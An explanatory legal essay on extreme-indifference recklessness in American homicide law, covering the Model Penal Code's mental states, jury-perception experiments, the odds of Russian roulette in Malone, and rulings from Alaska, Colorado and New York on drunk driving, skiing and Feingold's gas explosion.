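# Extreme-indifference recklessness and the Russian roulette comparison for catastrophic technology

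## When the law treats risk-taking as nearly equal to intent

Extreme indifference is the most serious form of recklessness in criminal law. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. It becomes extreme indifference when someone kills without meaning to, but takes so grave a risk with so little regard for human life that the law classes the death with intentional killings. In most American states, an ordinary reckless killing is manslaughter, while one committed with extreme indifference is murder. Older courts called this depraved-heart murder, and many lawyers still do.

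The standard example is Russian roulette. A player loads one cartridge into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone and pulls the trigger. The gun probably won't fire, and the player may hope it doesn't, but if it fires and kills the person, American law treats the death as murder.

Critics of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) also use the Russian roulette example against companies that build systems they themselves say might cause a catastrophe. The critics mean that this conduct belongs near the top of the scale of culpability, above the many kinds of risky conduct that are careless or even criminal but nothing like murder. Whether they are right depends on what makes taking a risk that culpable, a question much older than AI.

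### The four mental states

Until the middle of the twentieth century, American criminal codes described guilty states of mind in a confusing mix of inherited terms such as malice, wilfulness and general or specific intent. In the 1950s the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, set out to replace them. Its Model Penal Code of 1962, which legislatures could adopt or adapt, reduced the list to purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) reports that thirty-six states had largely replaced their old criminal codes with it by 1983.

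A scenario from Shen and colleagues' experiments can illustrate all four. A man named John is carrying wooden planks and drops some on a bike trail, and two cyclists crash.

John acts purposely if causing the crash is his conscious object, so he leaves the planks on the trail because he wants the cyclists to hit them. He acts knowingly if he is aware that a crash is practically certain, whether or not he wants one. For example, he sees the cyclists coming round the bend and is sure they cannot stop, but leaves the planks there because he would rather get on with his carpentry. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as when he knows that people ride along the trail and that somebody may well hit the planks, but walks off anyway. He acts negligently if he should be aware of such a risk but is not, as when the planks slide off his shoulder while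 he is thinking about something else.

For recklessness, the Code also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Simons (2003) points out in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* that this makes recklessness a mixture. It depends on the fact of whether John was aware of the risk and on other people's judgement of whether running it was a gross deviation.

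Purpose differs from knowledge in what the actor wants, and recklessness differs from negligence in whether he notices the danger. Knowledge and recklessness differ only in degree. Shen and colleagues give the example of a hunter who wants to shoot a bird. If he fires over a bystander's head and hits the bystander by mistake, he is reckless; if he fires through the bystander to reach the bird, he acts knowingly. He disregards a known risk in both cases, but in the second the risk is practically 100 per cent. The drafters never put a number on "practically certain", and Simons asks whether it means close to 100 per cent or whether 80 might be enough. Knowledge is also fairly new as a separate category for harmful results. Shen and colleagues find no express statement of it before an American treatise of the 1830s on federal Indian law.

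### From the crowd to section 210.2(1)(b)

The Code grades killings by these states of mind. In the text that Open Casebook's *Homicide* reproduces, a negligent killing is negligent homicide, a third-degree felony; a reckless killing is manslaughter, a second-degree felony; and a purposeful or knowing killing is murder, a first-degree felony.

Under Section 210.2(1)(b), a reckless killing is murder rather than manslaughter when it is committed "under circumstances manifesting extreme indifference to the value of human life". Suppose one of the cyclists dies. If John left the planks lying because he was in a hurry, he has probably committed manslaughter. If he laid them across the foot of a blind descent for the fun of watching riders swerve, he might face a murder charge. The prosecutor would have to prove everything that manslaughter requires and also persuade the jury that John showed extreme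 indifference, but would not have to show that he wanted a death or thought one practically certain. The same clause presumes recklessness and extreme indifference in anyone who kills while committing certain violent felonies, such as robbery, arson and kidnapping.

The idea was older than its 1962 wording. Murder at common law required "malice aforethought". Singleton (1982) explains in *Neitzel v. State*, a decision of Alaska's Court of Appeals, that the "aforethought" part fell into disuse, which left malice as the element that separated murder from lesser killings. Malice mostly meant an intent to kill without justification, excuse or mitigation, but it could exist without any wish to kill. In the fourth volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769), William Blackstone wrote that a man who deliberately fires a gun into a crowd is a murderer, even if he has no particular victim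 in mind. Blackstone thought the act showed the man to be an enemy of mankind in general.

Later judges expressed the same thought by describing the killer's character. The treatise chapter *Murder* collects their phrases, which include "an abandoned heart", "an abandoned and malignant heart" and "a depravity of mind". Singleton prefers the drier account of Rollin Perkins, a twentieth-century treatise writer, who wrote that this kind of killer foresees a likely harm and disregards it so heedlessly that "it differs little in the scale of moral blameworthiness from an actual intent". Perkins's examples were people who shoot into a house, a train or a car that others may be occupying. The Code kept the category but dropped the language about hearts and minds. Its adverb also served to mark murder as much worse than what lawyers now call criminal negligence, which many older opinions had called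 "recklessness".

American law generally treats extreme-indifference killing as nearly equal to intentional killing, but the grading varies by jurisdiction. The Model Penal Code puts both in a single offence of murder. States that divide murder into degrees almost always place extreme-indifference, or "depraved-heart", killings in the second degree, below premeditated ones. Pennsylvania has a third degree for every murder that is neither intentional nor committed in the course of a felony.

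Other legal systems draw the line elsewhere. English murder requires intent to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) proposes splitting murder into two degrees, one for an intention to kill and one for an intention to cause serious injury, and keeping reckless killing in a third tier as manslaughter. The Commission, the statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales, acknowledges a substantial body of opinion that reckless killing is among the most culpable kinds. Its consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and it is now analysing the responses, with further papers on defences and sentencing due in summer 2027. Final recommendations should follow in 2028, according to Rozenberg in *Murder, she wrote*. German and Italian courts treat some of the cases that Americans call extreme indifference as intentional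 killings under dolus eventualis, the lowest form of intent, in which a person foresees a possible death and accepts it.

### Why indifference counts as much as purpose

The drafters explained their reasons in an official commentary, which Singleton quotes at length. Recklessness, they wrote, presupposes awareness of a substantial risk of death, one too great for any valid purpose of the conduct to justify. (The Code makes an exception for people who miss a danger because they got drunk but would have noticed it sober. They count as reckless, partly because getting that drunk has no social value to weigh against the risk.) But risks vary in degree, and people take them for many different reasons, so the law must have some way to identify the cases that should be classed with purpose and knowledge.

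The drafters asked why purpose and knowledge matter in grading a homicide. They answered that a person who kills purposely or knowingly, without provocation or other mitigation, shows extreme indifference to the value of human life. Some people who kill recklessly show the same indifference. If that indifference is what makes a purposeful killing so grave, a reckless killing that shows as much of it deserves the same grade.

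A critic could object to the first step. Someone who sets out to kill does more than fail to value a life. He makes the death his aim, adjusts his efforts to achieve it, and counts the victim's survival as a failure. The roulette player does none of this, and a person might reasonably think the difference justifies treating the two differently.

The argument is stronger if it starts with a killer who knows he will cause a death but does not want to. The hunter who fires through the bystander does not want him dead and would be glad if he survived, but he is still a murderer under the Code. Wanting the death therefore cannot be essential to murder. The hunter is willing to sacrifice another person's life for his own goal, and someone who takes a smaller chance of killing may be just as willing. The treatise chapter reports a similar judicial test, under which the killer "as good as" intended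 the death and showed an "unwillingness to prefer the life of another person to his own objectives". The argument does not settle how small the chance can be before the two cases stop being alike.

The drafters left it to the trier of fact, usually a jury, to decide whether recklessness is extreme enough, which they wrote "is not a question, it is submitted, that can be further clarified". The jury is to be instructed that recklessness is murder if it can fairly be assimilated to purpose or knowledge, and manslaughter if it is less extreme. The drafters gave examples from decided cases, including a roulette conviction, a man who claimed he had fired over his victim's head only to scare him, and a man who threw a heavy beer glass at a woman carrying a lighted oil lamp. They also reviewed the more elaborate definitions that various states had tried, and concluded that these gave jurors less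 guidance than the plain phrase did.

The extreme-indifference test is uncomfortably circular, since it asks jurors to treat as murder whatever recklessness is bad enough to be murder. Neitzel, the defendant in the Alaska case, argued that reckless murder and reckless manslaughter were the same crime, as at least one scholar had already said of New York's version. Singleton rejected this argument and named four factors for jurors to weigh. English lawyers have a similar dispute about gross negligence manslaughter, where the jury must decide whether conduct was so bad as to require criminal sanction. The Law Commission reports the criticism that this test is circular and leaves jurors to set a standard that the law should fix. Simons sees the American provision as a sign of trouble with the Code's whole scheme, because the drafters reduced guilty mental states to four and then added a fifth,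 traditional one for the most serious crime.

In the drafters' defence, a fixed threshold would have had to cover gunmen, drivers and people throwing beer glasses, whose reasons and precautions have little in common. But because the grade has no stated minimum probability, nobody can tell from the statute whether a one per cent chance of killing is enough.

### Whether lay people separate knowing from reckless harm

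Letting jurors decide the grade of the offense makes sense only if they see states of mind roughly as the Code does. If knowledge links purpose to extreme recklessness, it also matters whether ordinary people think causing harm knowingly is much worse than causing it recklessly.

Early studies disagreed about whether people distinguish reckless from knowing harm. In a 1992 study described by Shen and colleagues, Laurence Severance, Jane Goodman and Elizabeth Loftus asked 46 undergraduates to rank versions of short stories by how much punishment each deserved. The students reliably distinguished intentional from negligent harm but not the categories in between, and the legal definitions did not help them. In a 1995 book, Paul Robinson and John Darley found that their subjects assigned more punishment at every step, including from reckless to knowing. Both teams showed each subject all the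 versions of a story together, which made the differences hard to miss, and neither sample closely resembled a jury.

Shen and colleagues designed their experiments to avoid these faults. They wrote thirty situations like the one with the planks. Ten ended in death or serious injury, ten in moderate harm, and ten in slight harm or none. Each situation had five three-sentence versions (purposeful, knowing, reckless, negligent and blameless), which differed essentially only in the middle sentence. Nine professors of criminal law read all 150 texts and identified the intended mental state 84 per cent of the time. The researchers then recruited 1,326 adults online from 47 states. In the main experiments, each person saw only one version of any situation.

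In the first experiment, 196 people rated from 0 to 9 how much punishment John deserved, without seeing any legal definitions. However serious the outcome, they rated purposeful harm highest, negligent harm lower and blameless harm lowest. Knowing and reckless harm fell in the middle, and their ratings differed significantly in only six of the thirty situations. In one of those six, people punished the reckless John more. Another 96 people read the Code's definitions beforehand, and 97 had them on the screen throughout, but neither group distinguished knowing from reckless harm much better.

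Another 201 people tried to match each story to a definition, and guessing would have been right about 20 per cent of the time. They correctly matched 88 per cent of the blameless stories and 78 per cent of the purposeful ones, but 50 per cent of the knowing stories, 48 per cent of the negligent ones and 40 per cent of the reckless ones.

If people punish recklessness about as severely as knowledge, the drafters' decision to put the worst reckless killings beside knowing ones fits common intuition. But participants ranked purposeful harm clearly above both. The results therefore do not support the stronger claim that taking a risk can be nearly as bad as killing on purpose, and they raise a doubt about the Code's decision to grade purposeful and knowing killings alike.

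Extreme indifference was also not among the five categories that Shen and colleagues tested, although some of their stories about recklessness came close to it. They rotated five phrases for each mental state so that participants would not sort the stories by keyword. In one of the phrases for recklessness, John realised that the harm was very likely, and in another he was conscious of the likelihood but simply did not care. Not caring is close to the Code's description of a murderer, so the apparent equality may come partly from stories that a jury could have put in the higher grade anyway. The researchers concede that some of their phrases could suggest a risk of more than one in two, and that emphasising John's choice to go ahead may have led participants to judge him more harshly.

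If people see ordinary recklessness as equal to knowledge, that is a problem for the Code too. Jurors who see no difference between recklessness and knowledge have no obvious place to draw the line within recklessness between manslaughter and murder. As possible remedies, Shen and colleagues suggest better jury instructions, new definitions, or giving up the distinction between knowing and reckless, perhaps only in homicide.

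It is also unclear whether participants weighed knowing and reckless states of mind equally or confused them. In a final experiment, 150 people practised sorting stories before rating other stories for punishment, and the researchers concluded that confusion in sorting was the more likely cause. Yet even participants who sorted at least three-quarters of the stories correctly did not punish knowing harm significantly more than reckless harm. The lack of a significant difference in a given situation also does not prove that none exists, because 196 people spread over five versions give only about 39 ratings for each.

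Follow-up research has mostly examined this confusion. *Contrasting Guilty Minds* tested whether people understand "knowingly" and "recklessly" differently depending on which other terms they see. If they do, a jury choosing between two charges might interpret "reckless" differently than it would if it saw all four terms. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) examines how potential jurors attribute mental states within an established legal framework, and *The Misjudgment of Criminal Responsibility* examines how reliably and accurately mock jurors do so. In *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, Jones, Montague and Yaffe studied the person acting instead of the person judging. Using brain scans and a machine-learning algorithm, they found that knowing and reckless states differ. The Code's distinction may therefore reflect a real difference in defendants' mental states that jurors still find hard to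 detect, because their evidence consists largely of the act and its circumstances.

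## Two court opinions that set the scale: Malone (1946) and Neitzel (1982)

The Model Penal Code's drafters used the roulette conviction in *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), a Supreme Court of Pennsylvania case, as an example. In *Neitzel v. State* (1982), Singleton compared roulette with drunk driving. Both opinions put odds on dangerous acts, and together they give a rough scale of how dangerous conduct must be before a resulting death counts as murder. The scale has wide gaps, and the odds mean little without considering why the person acted.

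### The shooting of William Long

In February 1945, James Malone, 17, and his mother were living with the Long family in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, while his father and brother served in the armed forces. Malone was friends with the Longs' 13-year-old son, William. Malone got a .32 revolver at his uncle's house, and the next day William took a cartridge for it from his father's room.

That evening Malone went to the cinema with the gun in his raincoat pocket and afterwards met William at a dairy store. While they sat at the back, Malone put the cartridge in the chamber to the right of the firing pin and closed the gun. They moved to the lunch counter and ate. Malone suggested a game of "Russian Poker", and William said, "I don't care; go ahead." Malone held the gun against William's right side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull. Malone asked William whether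 he had hit him and said he was sorry. William died two days later.

A jury convicted Malone of second-degree murder, and he received a sentence of five to ten years. He appealed, arguing that the facts supported at most involuntary manslaughter. Chief Justice Maxey, writing for the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, rejected the argument. Pennsylvania then had two degrees of murder. The first required a specific intent to kill, but the second required only malice. Maxey found malice in Malone's decision to commit an "uncalled-for act" with callous disregard for the harm it was likely to do to others. The prosecution did not have to show a motive.

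Much of the opinion deals with the word "accidental". The trial judge had told the jurors to acquit Malone if they had a reasonable doubt about whether the killing was accidental or intentional. Maxey thought this badly wrong, because a death can be an accident even when the act that causes it is not. If Malone had carelessly knocked William off his stool and the fall had killed him, both the act and the death would have been accidents. But Malone meant to press the muzzle against William and pull the trigger, and only the death was unintended. The judge's mistake gave Malone no ground for appeal because it had favoured him, and the jurors had apparently worked out the distinction themselves.

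Because Maxey's definition includes the word "uncalled-for", malice depends on the lack of any good reason for the act as well as on its danger. Any fun the boys expected from the game evidently did not count as a good reason. Maxey quoted William's "go ahead" but did not discuss it. Nobody would expect those words from a 13-year-old to license a friend to shoot him, but the omission means that *Malone* offers little guidance on victims who really do agree to a risk.

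### The arithmetic of the revolver

Maxey wrote that the consequences of Malone's three attempts to fire were "at least sixty per cent certain". The figure follows from his description of the game as one for a revolver with five chambers. Each pull of the trigger turns the cylinder by one chamber, so if the cylinder starts in a random position and nobody spins it again, three pulls bring three of the five chambers under the hammer. The chance that one of them holds the cartridge is 3/5, or 60 per cent.

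Spinning the cylinder before each pull gives a lower figure. Each pull then has a 4/5 chance of being harmless, whatever happened before. The chance that all three are harmless is (4/5)³, or 51.2 per cent, so the chance that the gun fires is 48.8 per cent. A six-chamber revolver, which Singleton assumed in *Neitzel*, lowers both figures.

| Revolver with one cartridge | One pull | Three pulls, one spin at the start | Three pulls, a spin before each |
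|---|---|---|---|
| Five chambers | 20% | 60% | 48.8% |
| Six chambers | 16.7% | 50% | 42.1% |

Maxey's "at least" is therefore too strong. Sixty per cent is right for three pulls of a five-chamber revolver that nobody spins between pulls, but too high for the other versions. The figure is also the chance that the gun fires, which is a little higher than the chance that somebody dies.

The 60 per cent figure also depends on treating the three pulls as one act. If the cylinder isn't spun between pulls, the risk rises from one in five on the first pull to one in four on the second and one in three on the third. The pull that killed William therefore carried a risk of about 33 per cent. Combining the pulls is reasonable here, since Malone made all three in one short game. But the odds attributed to someone who repeats a smaller risk then depend on where a court starts counting. If the gun had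 fired on Malone's first pull, the same reasoning would have given 20 per cent.

None of these calculations fits Malone's account, because he did not claim to have relied on a random spin. He testified that the cartridge was one place to the right of the chamber in line to fire, and that he did not "expect to have the gun go off." If he left the cylinder where it was, chance did not decide the shot. In a five-chamber revolver that turns before it fires, a cartridge in that position comes up on the first pull if the cylinder turns one way and on the fourth if it turns the other. Malone may have thought he was safe for three pulls. The gun fired on the third, so either he was wrong about the cartridge's position, the cylinder had moved, or the revolver did not work as he supposed, and Maxey does not explain which.

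So even the standard example of extreme indifference rests partly on a mistaken belief about the odds. The sixty per cent figure assumes that the one cartridge was in a random place in the cylinder. Malone himself may have believed that the gun was much less likely to fire. Under the Code's definitions, this difference could change the crime, because a person who honestly believes that a gun cannot fire does not consciously disregard a risk and is at most negligent.

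The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania instead used a test for malice that referred to a death the defendant "must reasonably anticipate", which leaves less room for a foolish but honest mistake. Maxey relied on Malone's knowledge that the revolver held a cartridge when he pressed it into William's side.

The conviction can also be upheld under the Code's stricter test, though the argument is weaker. Anyone who plays at odds of one in five can truthfully say he did not expect the gun to fire, without having been sure that it wouldn't. Malone's choice of game also suggests that he knew there was some danger, unless he was only bluffing to scare his friend. The jury believed that he had not meant to kill William, but we can't tell from its verdict whether it also believed him about the chamber.

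### When the players aim at themselves

In the game as Maxey described it, the players take turns holding the gun to their own heads. Malone never did, so only William was in danger. In *Commonwealth v. Atencio* (Wilkins, 1963), the highest court of Massachusetts considered a case in which three men played the game as Maxey described it.

On a Sunday in October 1961, James Atencio, James Marshall and Stewart Britch spent the day drinking wine in Britch's room in a Boston rooming house. In the evening the conversation turned to Russian roulette. Marshall checked that the revolver held one cartridge, spun it on his arm, pointed it at his own head and pulled the trigger. Nothing happened. Atencio did the same with the same result and passed the gun to Britch, who spun it, put it to his head and fired a shot that killed him.

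A jury convicted both survivors of manslaughter and of illegally carrying a firearm. The court upheld the manslaughter convictions but reversed the firearm convictions, because "carrying" a gun implied moving around with it and the men had only held it during the game.

On appeal the men argued that they had played three separate games of solitaire. They said each had risked only his own life, and Britch would have died when he pulled the trigger whether or not they had gone first. Wilkins answered that a jury could find "mutual encouragement in a joint enterprise". The survivors may have had no duty to stop Britch from playing, but they had a duty not to join in. Britch's choice to play would probably have prevented his estate from suing them, but the state had its own interest in his not being killed, which he could not waive.

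The defence relied on decisions by courts in Pennsylvania and Georgia that had cleared drivers whose opponents died in drag races. Wilkins distinguished those cases by the kind of risk. The result of a race depends largely on how well each competitor drives, so a driver who crashes has contributed to the outcome. In roulette, unless the gun misfires, the result depends only on where the cartridge has stopped. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not explain why encouraging someone to drive dangerously should matter less than encouraging him to gamble.

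If three players each spin a six-chamber revolver and pull the trigger, the chance that one of them will be shot is 42.1 per cent, the same as for a single victim when the cylinder is spun before each of three pulls. The danger in the Boston room was thus roughly comparable to the danger at the lunch counter. The main differences were that Britch played willingly, that he held the gun himself, and that the defendants had taken the same chance.

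*Atencio* does not show that these differences turned murder into manslaughter, because the prosecutors had charged only manslaughter and the court never considered whether the men might have been guilty of murder. Singleton quotes a commentary on Alaska's 1978 criminal code in which the state's legislators gave persuading a person to play Russian roulette as an example of extreme-indifference murder. So a killing can be extreme-indifference murder even if the victim agreed to play. But persuading someone to play is worse than merely joining him, and the court in *Atencio* left open who had suggested the game.

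### Neitzel's rifle and the four factors

Stanley Neitzel killed his girlfriend, Irene Reedy, with a rifle while she sat on the ground. He fired several shots directly at her, many of which hit the ground within an inch of her, before one hit her in the head. Witnesses could not tell whether he was punishing her for drinking his vodka, trying to frighten her, showing off his aim or having fun. He had been drinking heavily and said he remembered nothing. A jury convicted him of second-degree murder under Alaska's version of the extreme-indifference provision.

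In Neitzel's appeal, the court had to decide what mental state the crime required. The state argued for a standard close to negligence, under which Neitzel's awareness of the danger to Reedy would not matter. Singleton rejected that standard and held that, to be guilty, Neitzel had to know he was firing a gun and be reckless about where Reedy was and whether she would die. His drunkenness could not help him, because Alaska had adopted the Code's exception for drunken defendants.

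Singleton then set out what jurors should weigh when they decide whether a killing was negligent, reckless or murderous. He drew on treatises by George Fletcher and by Wayne LaFave and Austin Scott, and arrived at four factors:

- the social utility of the conduct;
- the size of the risk, which includes both the harm that a person could foresee and how likely it was;
- the person's knowledge of the risk;
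- any precautions the person took to reduce it.

Manslaughter and murder both require awareness of the danger, so knowledge cannot separate them in the same way that it separates negligent homicide from manslaughter. In *Jeffries v. State*, a later decision of the same court, Mannheimer (2004) clarified that, for murder, jurors should ask whether the defendant's awareness of the risk went beyond the level that recklessness already requires.

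To separate manslaughter from murder, Singleton suggested that jurors pay particular attention to utility and precautions, but he called the likelihood of death the most important consideration. In his first example, a drunk driver on his way home from a bar may have as little as "one chance in a thousand" of killing or badly hurting someone, and a resulting death can still be manslaughter. Murder requires a much greater risk. His second example was Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, in which each pull carries a one-in-six chance of death or serious injury and the game has no useful purpose. Singleton thought this combination showed extreme indifference.

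The roulette figure is about 167 times the drunk-driving figure. Singleton did not say where between them manslaughter becomes murder, so it is unclear how he would have classified a purposeless act with a one in a hundred, or one in twenty, chance of killing someone. Neither figure is a minimum. He chose roulette because it falls clearly on the murder side, and he offered the drunk-driving odds as an illustration, without citing data.

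Singleton also kept the harm constant, comparing only the odds, because the foreseeable harm in both crimes is a death and neither a drunk driver nor a roulette player usually threatens many people. The Colorado Supreme Court came closer to addressing scale in *People v. Hall* (2000), which held that a risk may be substantial despite a low probability if the possible harm is great enough. But the court was defining ordinary recklessness, and its example was again a revolver pointed at one person's head. Neither decision specifies how many more deaths would make up for a lower probability.

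### Drunk drivers who crossed the line

Alaska's courts soon had to decide whether a drunk driver could be guilty of murder. Richard Pears, 19, got drunk in a bar and drove through stop signs and red lights until his passenger told him he was frightening her. When they left a second bar, two police officers told Pears he was too drunk to drive. He walked away until the officers were out of sight, then returned to his truck. Later he drove around a line of cars stopping at a red light, entered the intersection at speed and killed two people. *Pears v. State* (Coats, 1983) upheld Alaska's first murder conviction for a death caused by driving, which carried a sentence of twenty years.

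Coats quoted the one-in-a-thousand passage and treated the difference between manslaughter and murder as a question of degree for the jury to decide. He emphasised that murder charges for road deaths should be rare, and acknowledged that some courts elsewhere might not have allowed a murder charge in this case. A Wisconsin court, for example, had held that a drunk man who killed someone while drag racing down a town's main street could not be guilty of murder.

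Singleton agreed with the result but wrote separately to explain what made Pears worse than the usual drunk driver. Pears had ignored his passenger's warnings, deceived the police and narrowly missed several other vehicles before the crash. The near misses suggest that his driving was unusually dangerous, and together with the warnings they made it hard for him to say he had not understood the danger.

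In the same concurrence, Singleton placed reckless murder between ordinary recklessness and virtual certainty, and wrote that Pears's recklessness had to "approach knowledge" that death or serious injury was practically certain. This makes more sense as a statement about blame than about probability, because a probability reading would conflict with his own roulette example, where the risk is only 16.7 per cent. A person who repeatedly ignores direct warnings may treat other people's lives much as a knowing killer does, even if he is far from certain that anyone will die.

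The decision in Michael Jeffries's case relied even less on the odds of a death. Jeffries drank about twenty beers in a day, then set off to drive his girlfriend, Beulah Dean, home from a social club. He turned left slowly, directly in front of an oncoming car, and the collision killed her. That was his only reported driving lapse that night. But his blood alcohol level was 0.27 per cent, he had six earlier convictions for driving while intoxicated, his licence had been revoked for ten years, and he had refused court-ordered treatment four times. Mannheimer agreed with Jeffries that a typical drunk-driving death should be manslaughter. But he held that this case was not typical, because jurors could use this history to decide how indifferent Jeffries had been to the danger.

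Alaska's Supreme Court agreed. Eastaugh (2007), in *Jeffries v. State*, approved Singleton's four factors and added that especially strong evidence on one could make up for weak evidence on another. He accepted Jeffries's argument that murder requires a "very high" risk of death or serious injury, but thought a driver too drunk to notice oncoming cars posed a grave danger at every intersection he crossed.

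That reasoning is somewhat hard to fit on the scale. Jeffries's driving was dangerous, but the chance that a single drive home would kill someone was probably far below one in six, even for a driver as drunk as he was. If his conduct still belonged in the murder grade, that was in large part because of his record and the pointlessness of the drive, whereas in roulette it is because of the odds. A defendant could fairly object that this weakens the requirement of a "very high" risk. The court would answer that Jeffries knew the danger better than almost any other driver and chose to ignore it.

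### Why the courts refused to set a number

Singleton wrote that the likelihood of death needed for murder "is not susceptible to mathematical demonstration". The Colorado decision shows the danger of setting a number, even for the lesser crime of manslaughter. Nathan Hall, a former ski racer, was skiing fast and out of control down a slope at Vail when he flew off a knoll and hit and killed another skier, Allen Cobb. A county court dismissed the manslaughter charge, and a district court upheld the dismissal because it held that a risk was substantial only if death was more likely than not, and skiing too fast rarely kills anyone.

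The Colorado Supreme Court reversed this ruling and sent Hall for trial. A person who points a revolver with one cartridge at someone's head and pulls the trigger has at most a one in six chance of killing him, but the risk is obviously substantial. Under the district court's rule, that person would not even be guilty of manslaughter.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. The Colorado judges also considered a surgeon who performs an operation with a 75 per cent chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. The surgeon is not reckless, because the chance of saving the patient justifies the risk. Yet any threshold low enough to cover the roulette player's 16.7 per cent risk would also cover the surgeon's.

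The odds also depend on how one describes the act. "Skiing too fast for the conditions" is not very dangerous in general, and a detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain. But Hall was heading straight down a bumpy slope, off balance and unable to stop, with people below him. The court judged that more specific conduct, just as it would distinguish driving a truck from driving one with failing brakes. Each detail can change the probability, so even if a statute set a probability threshold, lawyers would still argue over which details to count.

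Eastaugh also relied on LaFave's treatise for the point that the relevant risk is the danger a defendant should recognise from the circumstances he knows, rather than "an abstract proposition of the mathematics of chance". This helps explain Malone, where the sixty per cent figure was only a calculation about a hypothetical spin. Malone knew that he had a loaded gun against another boy's body, and he had no good reason to pull the trigger even once.

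These arguments are persuasive against using a single number for every kind of act, but weaker against a minimum risk below which no killing could be murder, whatever the defendant's reasons or attitude. The surgeon would still be protected, because prosecutors would have to show that the risk was unjustifiable. A minimum would also give people some warning of where the gravest liability begins. Its drawback is that it would rule out murder convictions for people who take a small chance of killing for no reason, or who repeat a small risk until it becomes a large one. The Alaska courts preferred to leave such cases to juries.

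### How purpose and precautions can lower the grade

The purpose of an act can help a defendant at two stages. If it is good enough to justify the risk, as with the surgeon, the act is not reckless and there is no crime to grade. If it isn't, the act is reckless, but the purpose may still count against a finding of extreme indifference. A drunk driver's ordinary purpose of getting home may help him in this way, but the roulette player wants only the thrill of the danger.

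Singleton gave the example of a man who shoots at a lion to save the person it is attacking and hits the person instead. Shooting towards someone is usually the clearest case of extreme indifference, but here the good purpose may excuse it despite the size of the risk. He based the example on a real case in which a woman was shot during her rescue from a lioness and later sued. The jury cleared the defendant of gross negligence, but an appeal court sent the case back for trial on ordinary negligence.

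Courts can change their minds about how much a purpose is worth. In 1982 Singleton thought driving had some social utility even when the driver was drunk, although much less than usual. By 2007 Eastaugh thought the danger from an extremely drunk driver cancelled out that utility except in rare circumstances, such as taking a critically ill friend to hospital or having no other way to get home. The value of a dangerous act therefore depends on whether the person could have achieved the same thing more safely, so the availability of a taxi, a bus or a sober friend counts against a drunk driver.

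Precautions can reduce a killing from murder to manslaughter even when the purpose of the risk is poor. Singleton wrote that someone who recklessly takes an unjustifiable risk with another person's life may still not show extreme indifference if he takes "substantial precautions to minimize the risk". He gave no example, but suppose two men shoot at bottles beside a footpath for fun. One posts friends at both ends of the path to stop walkers, and the other posts no one. In each case a walker gets through unseen and a stray bullet kills her. If the fun did not justify the remaining danger, both men were reckless, but the man who posted lookouts has a much better argument that the death was manslaughter.

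His lookouts help him because they reduced the chance of a death and are evidence that he cared whether one happened. One can be true without the other, since a person may sincerely rely on a safeguard that does not work, or install an effective one only because an insurer demands it. Singleton did not say which should count for more. The word "substantial" suggests that good intentions are not enough and that the precaution must make a real difference to the danger. Malone may have thought he was taking a precaution when he put the cartridge in a chamber he did not expect to fire, but it would have been a poor one, since he could have played the same game with an empty gun.

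## People v. Feingold (2006): grave danger to many, but no death

Singleton's four factors cover both the danger a person creates and how little he does about it, and the Alaska courts did not have to choose between danger and attitude as the basis for the grade of the offense. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, faced that choice in People v. Feingold (2006). The defendant had endangered an apartment building full of people, but the trial judge did not think he was indifferent to their lives.

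### The explosion on the twelfth floor

In February 2003 Larry Feingold, a 52-year-old lawyer and administrative law judge, tried to kill himself in his twelfth-floor Manhattan apartment. According to *People v Feingold* (Smith, 2006), he sealed the door with tape, blew out the pilot lights on his stove, turned on the gas, took tranquillisers and fell asleep in front of the oven. He expected the gas to kill him. Several hours later a spark, apparently from the refrigerator, set off an explosion that wrecked his walls and heavily damaged a number of neighbouring apartments. Feingold survived, and nobody else was seriously hurt.

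Prosecutors charged Feingold with first-degree reckless endangerment, a felony that does not require anyone to be hurt. In New York, recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious injury is the second-degree offence, a misdemeanour. The first-degree offence requires a grave risk of death, recklessly created "under circumstances evincing a depraved indifference to human life". Depraved indifference is New York's term for extreme indifference.

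The state's murder statute contains the same phrase, and both sides in Feingold's case agreed that it had the same meaning there. First-degree endangerment therefore requires everything that extreme-indifference murder does except a death. Prosecutors did not need a victim, because the crime consists of creating the risk.

A judge tried Feingold without a jury and explained his verdict, which juries rarely do. He found that Feingold had been extremely reckless because of "his focus upon his troubles and himself," not because he lacked regard for other people's lives. The judge said he would have acquitted Feingold of the first-degree charge if he could, but he thought the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *People v. Register* (1983) made Feingold's attitude irrelevant. He therefore convicted Feingold, and sentenced him to five years' probation.

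The Court of Appeals voted four to three to overrule *Register* and reduce the conviction to the second degree. Smith wrote for the majority that depraved indifference is a culpable mental state, which prosecutors must prove like any other. He compared the verdict to convicting someone of larceny after a jury found that the person did not intend to take anything.

### Grading by the size of the risk

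*Register* began with a shooting in a crowded bar in Rochester in January 1977. The defendant had been drinking heavily, carried a loaded pistol and had said several times that he was going to kill somebody. After midnight he shot at a man who was arguing with his friend, hit someone else by mistake, then shot the first man in the stomach. As the customers ran for the doors, he turned and killed Marvin Lindsey, an acquaintance who was walking past, for reasons nobody could explain. The jury acquitted him of intentional murder but convicted him of depraved-indifference murder.

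The defendant argued on appeal that the jurors should have considered how drunk he was. His drinking mattered only if depraved indifference was a state of mind, which a man may be too drunk to have, rather than a description of the situation he had created. Judge Simons (not the legal scholar Kenneth Simons), writing for a majority of four to three, held that it described the situation and that recklessness was the only mental state the crime required. Depraved indifference meant "the factual setting in which the risk creating conduct must occur", and jurors were to assess it by how great the risk was. Murder required a very substantial risk of death, while a substantial risk was enough for manslaughter.

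Jasen, dissenting in *People v. Register*, thought the legislature had meant depraved indifference to be part of the defendant's mental state. He also predicted that prosecutors would start using the depraved indifference murder charge for intentional killings.

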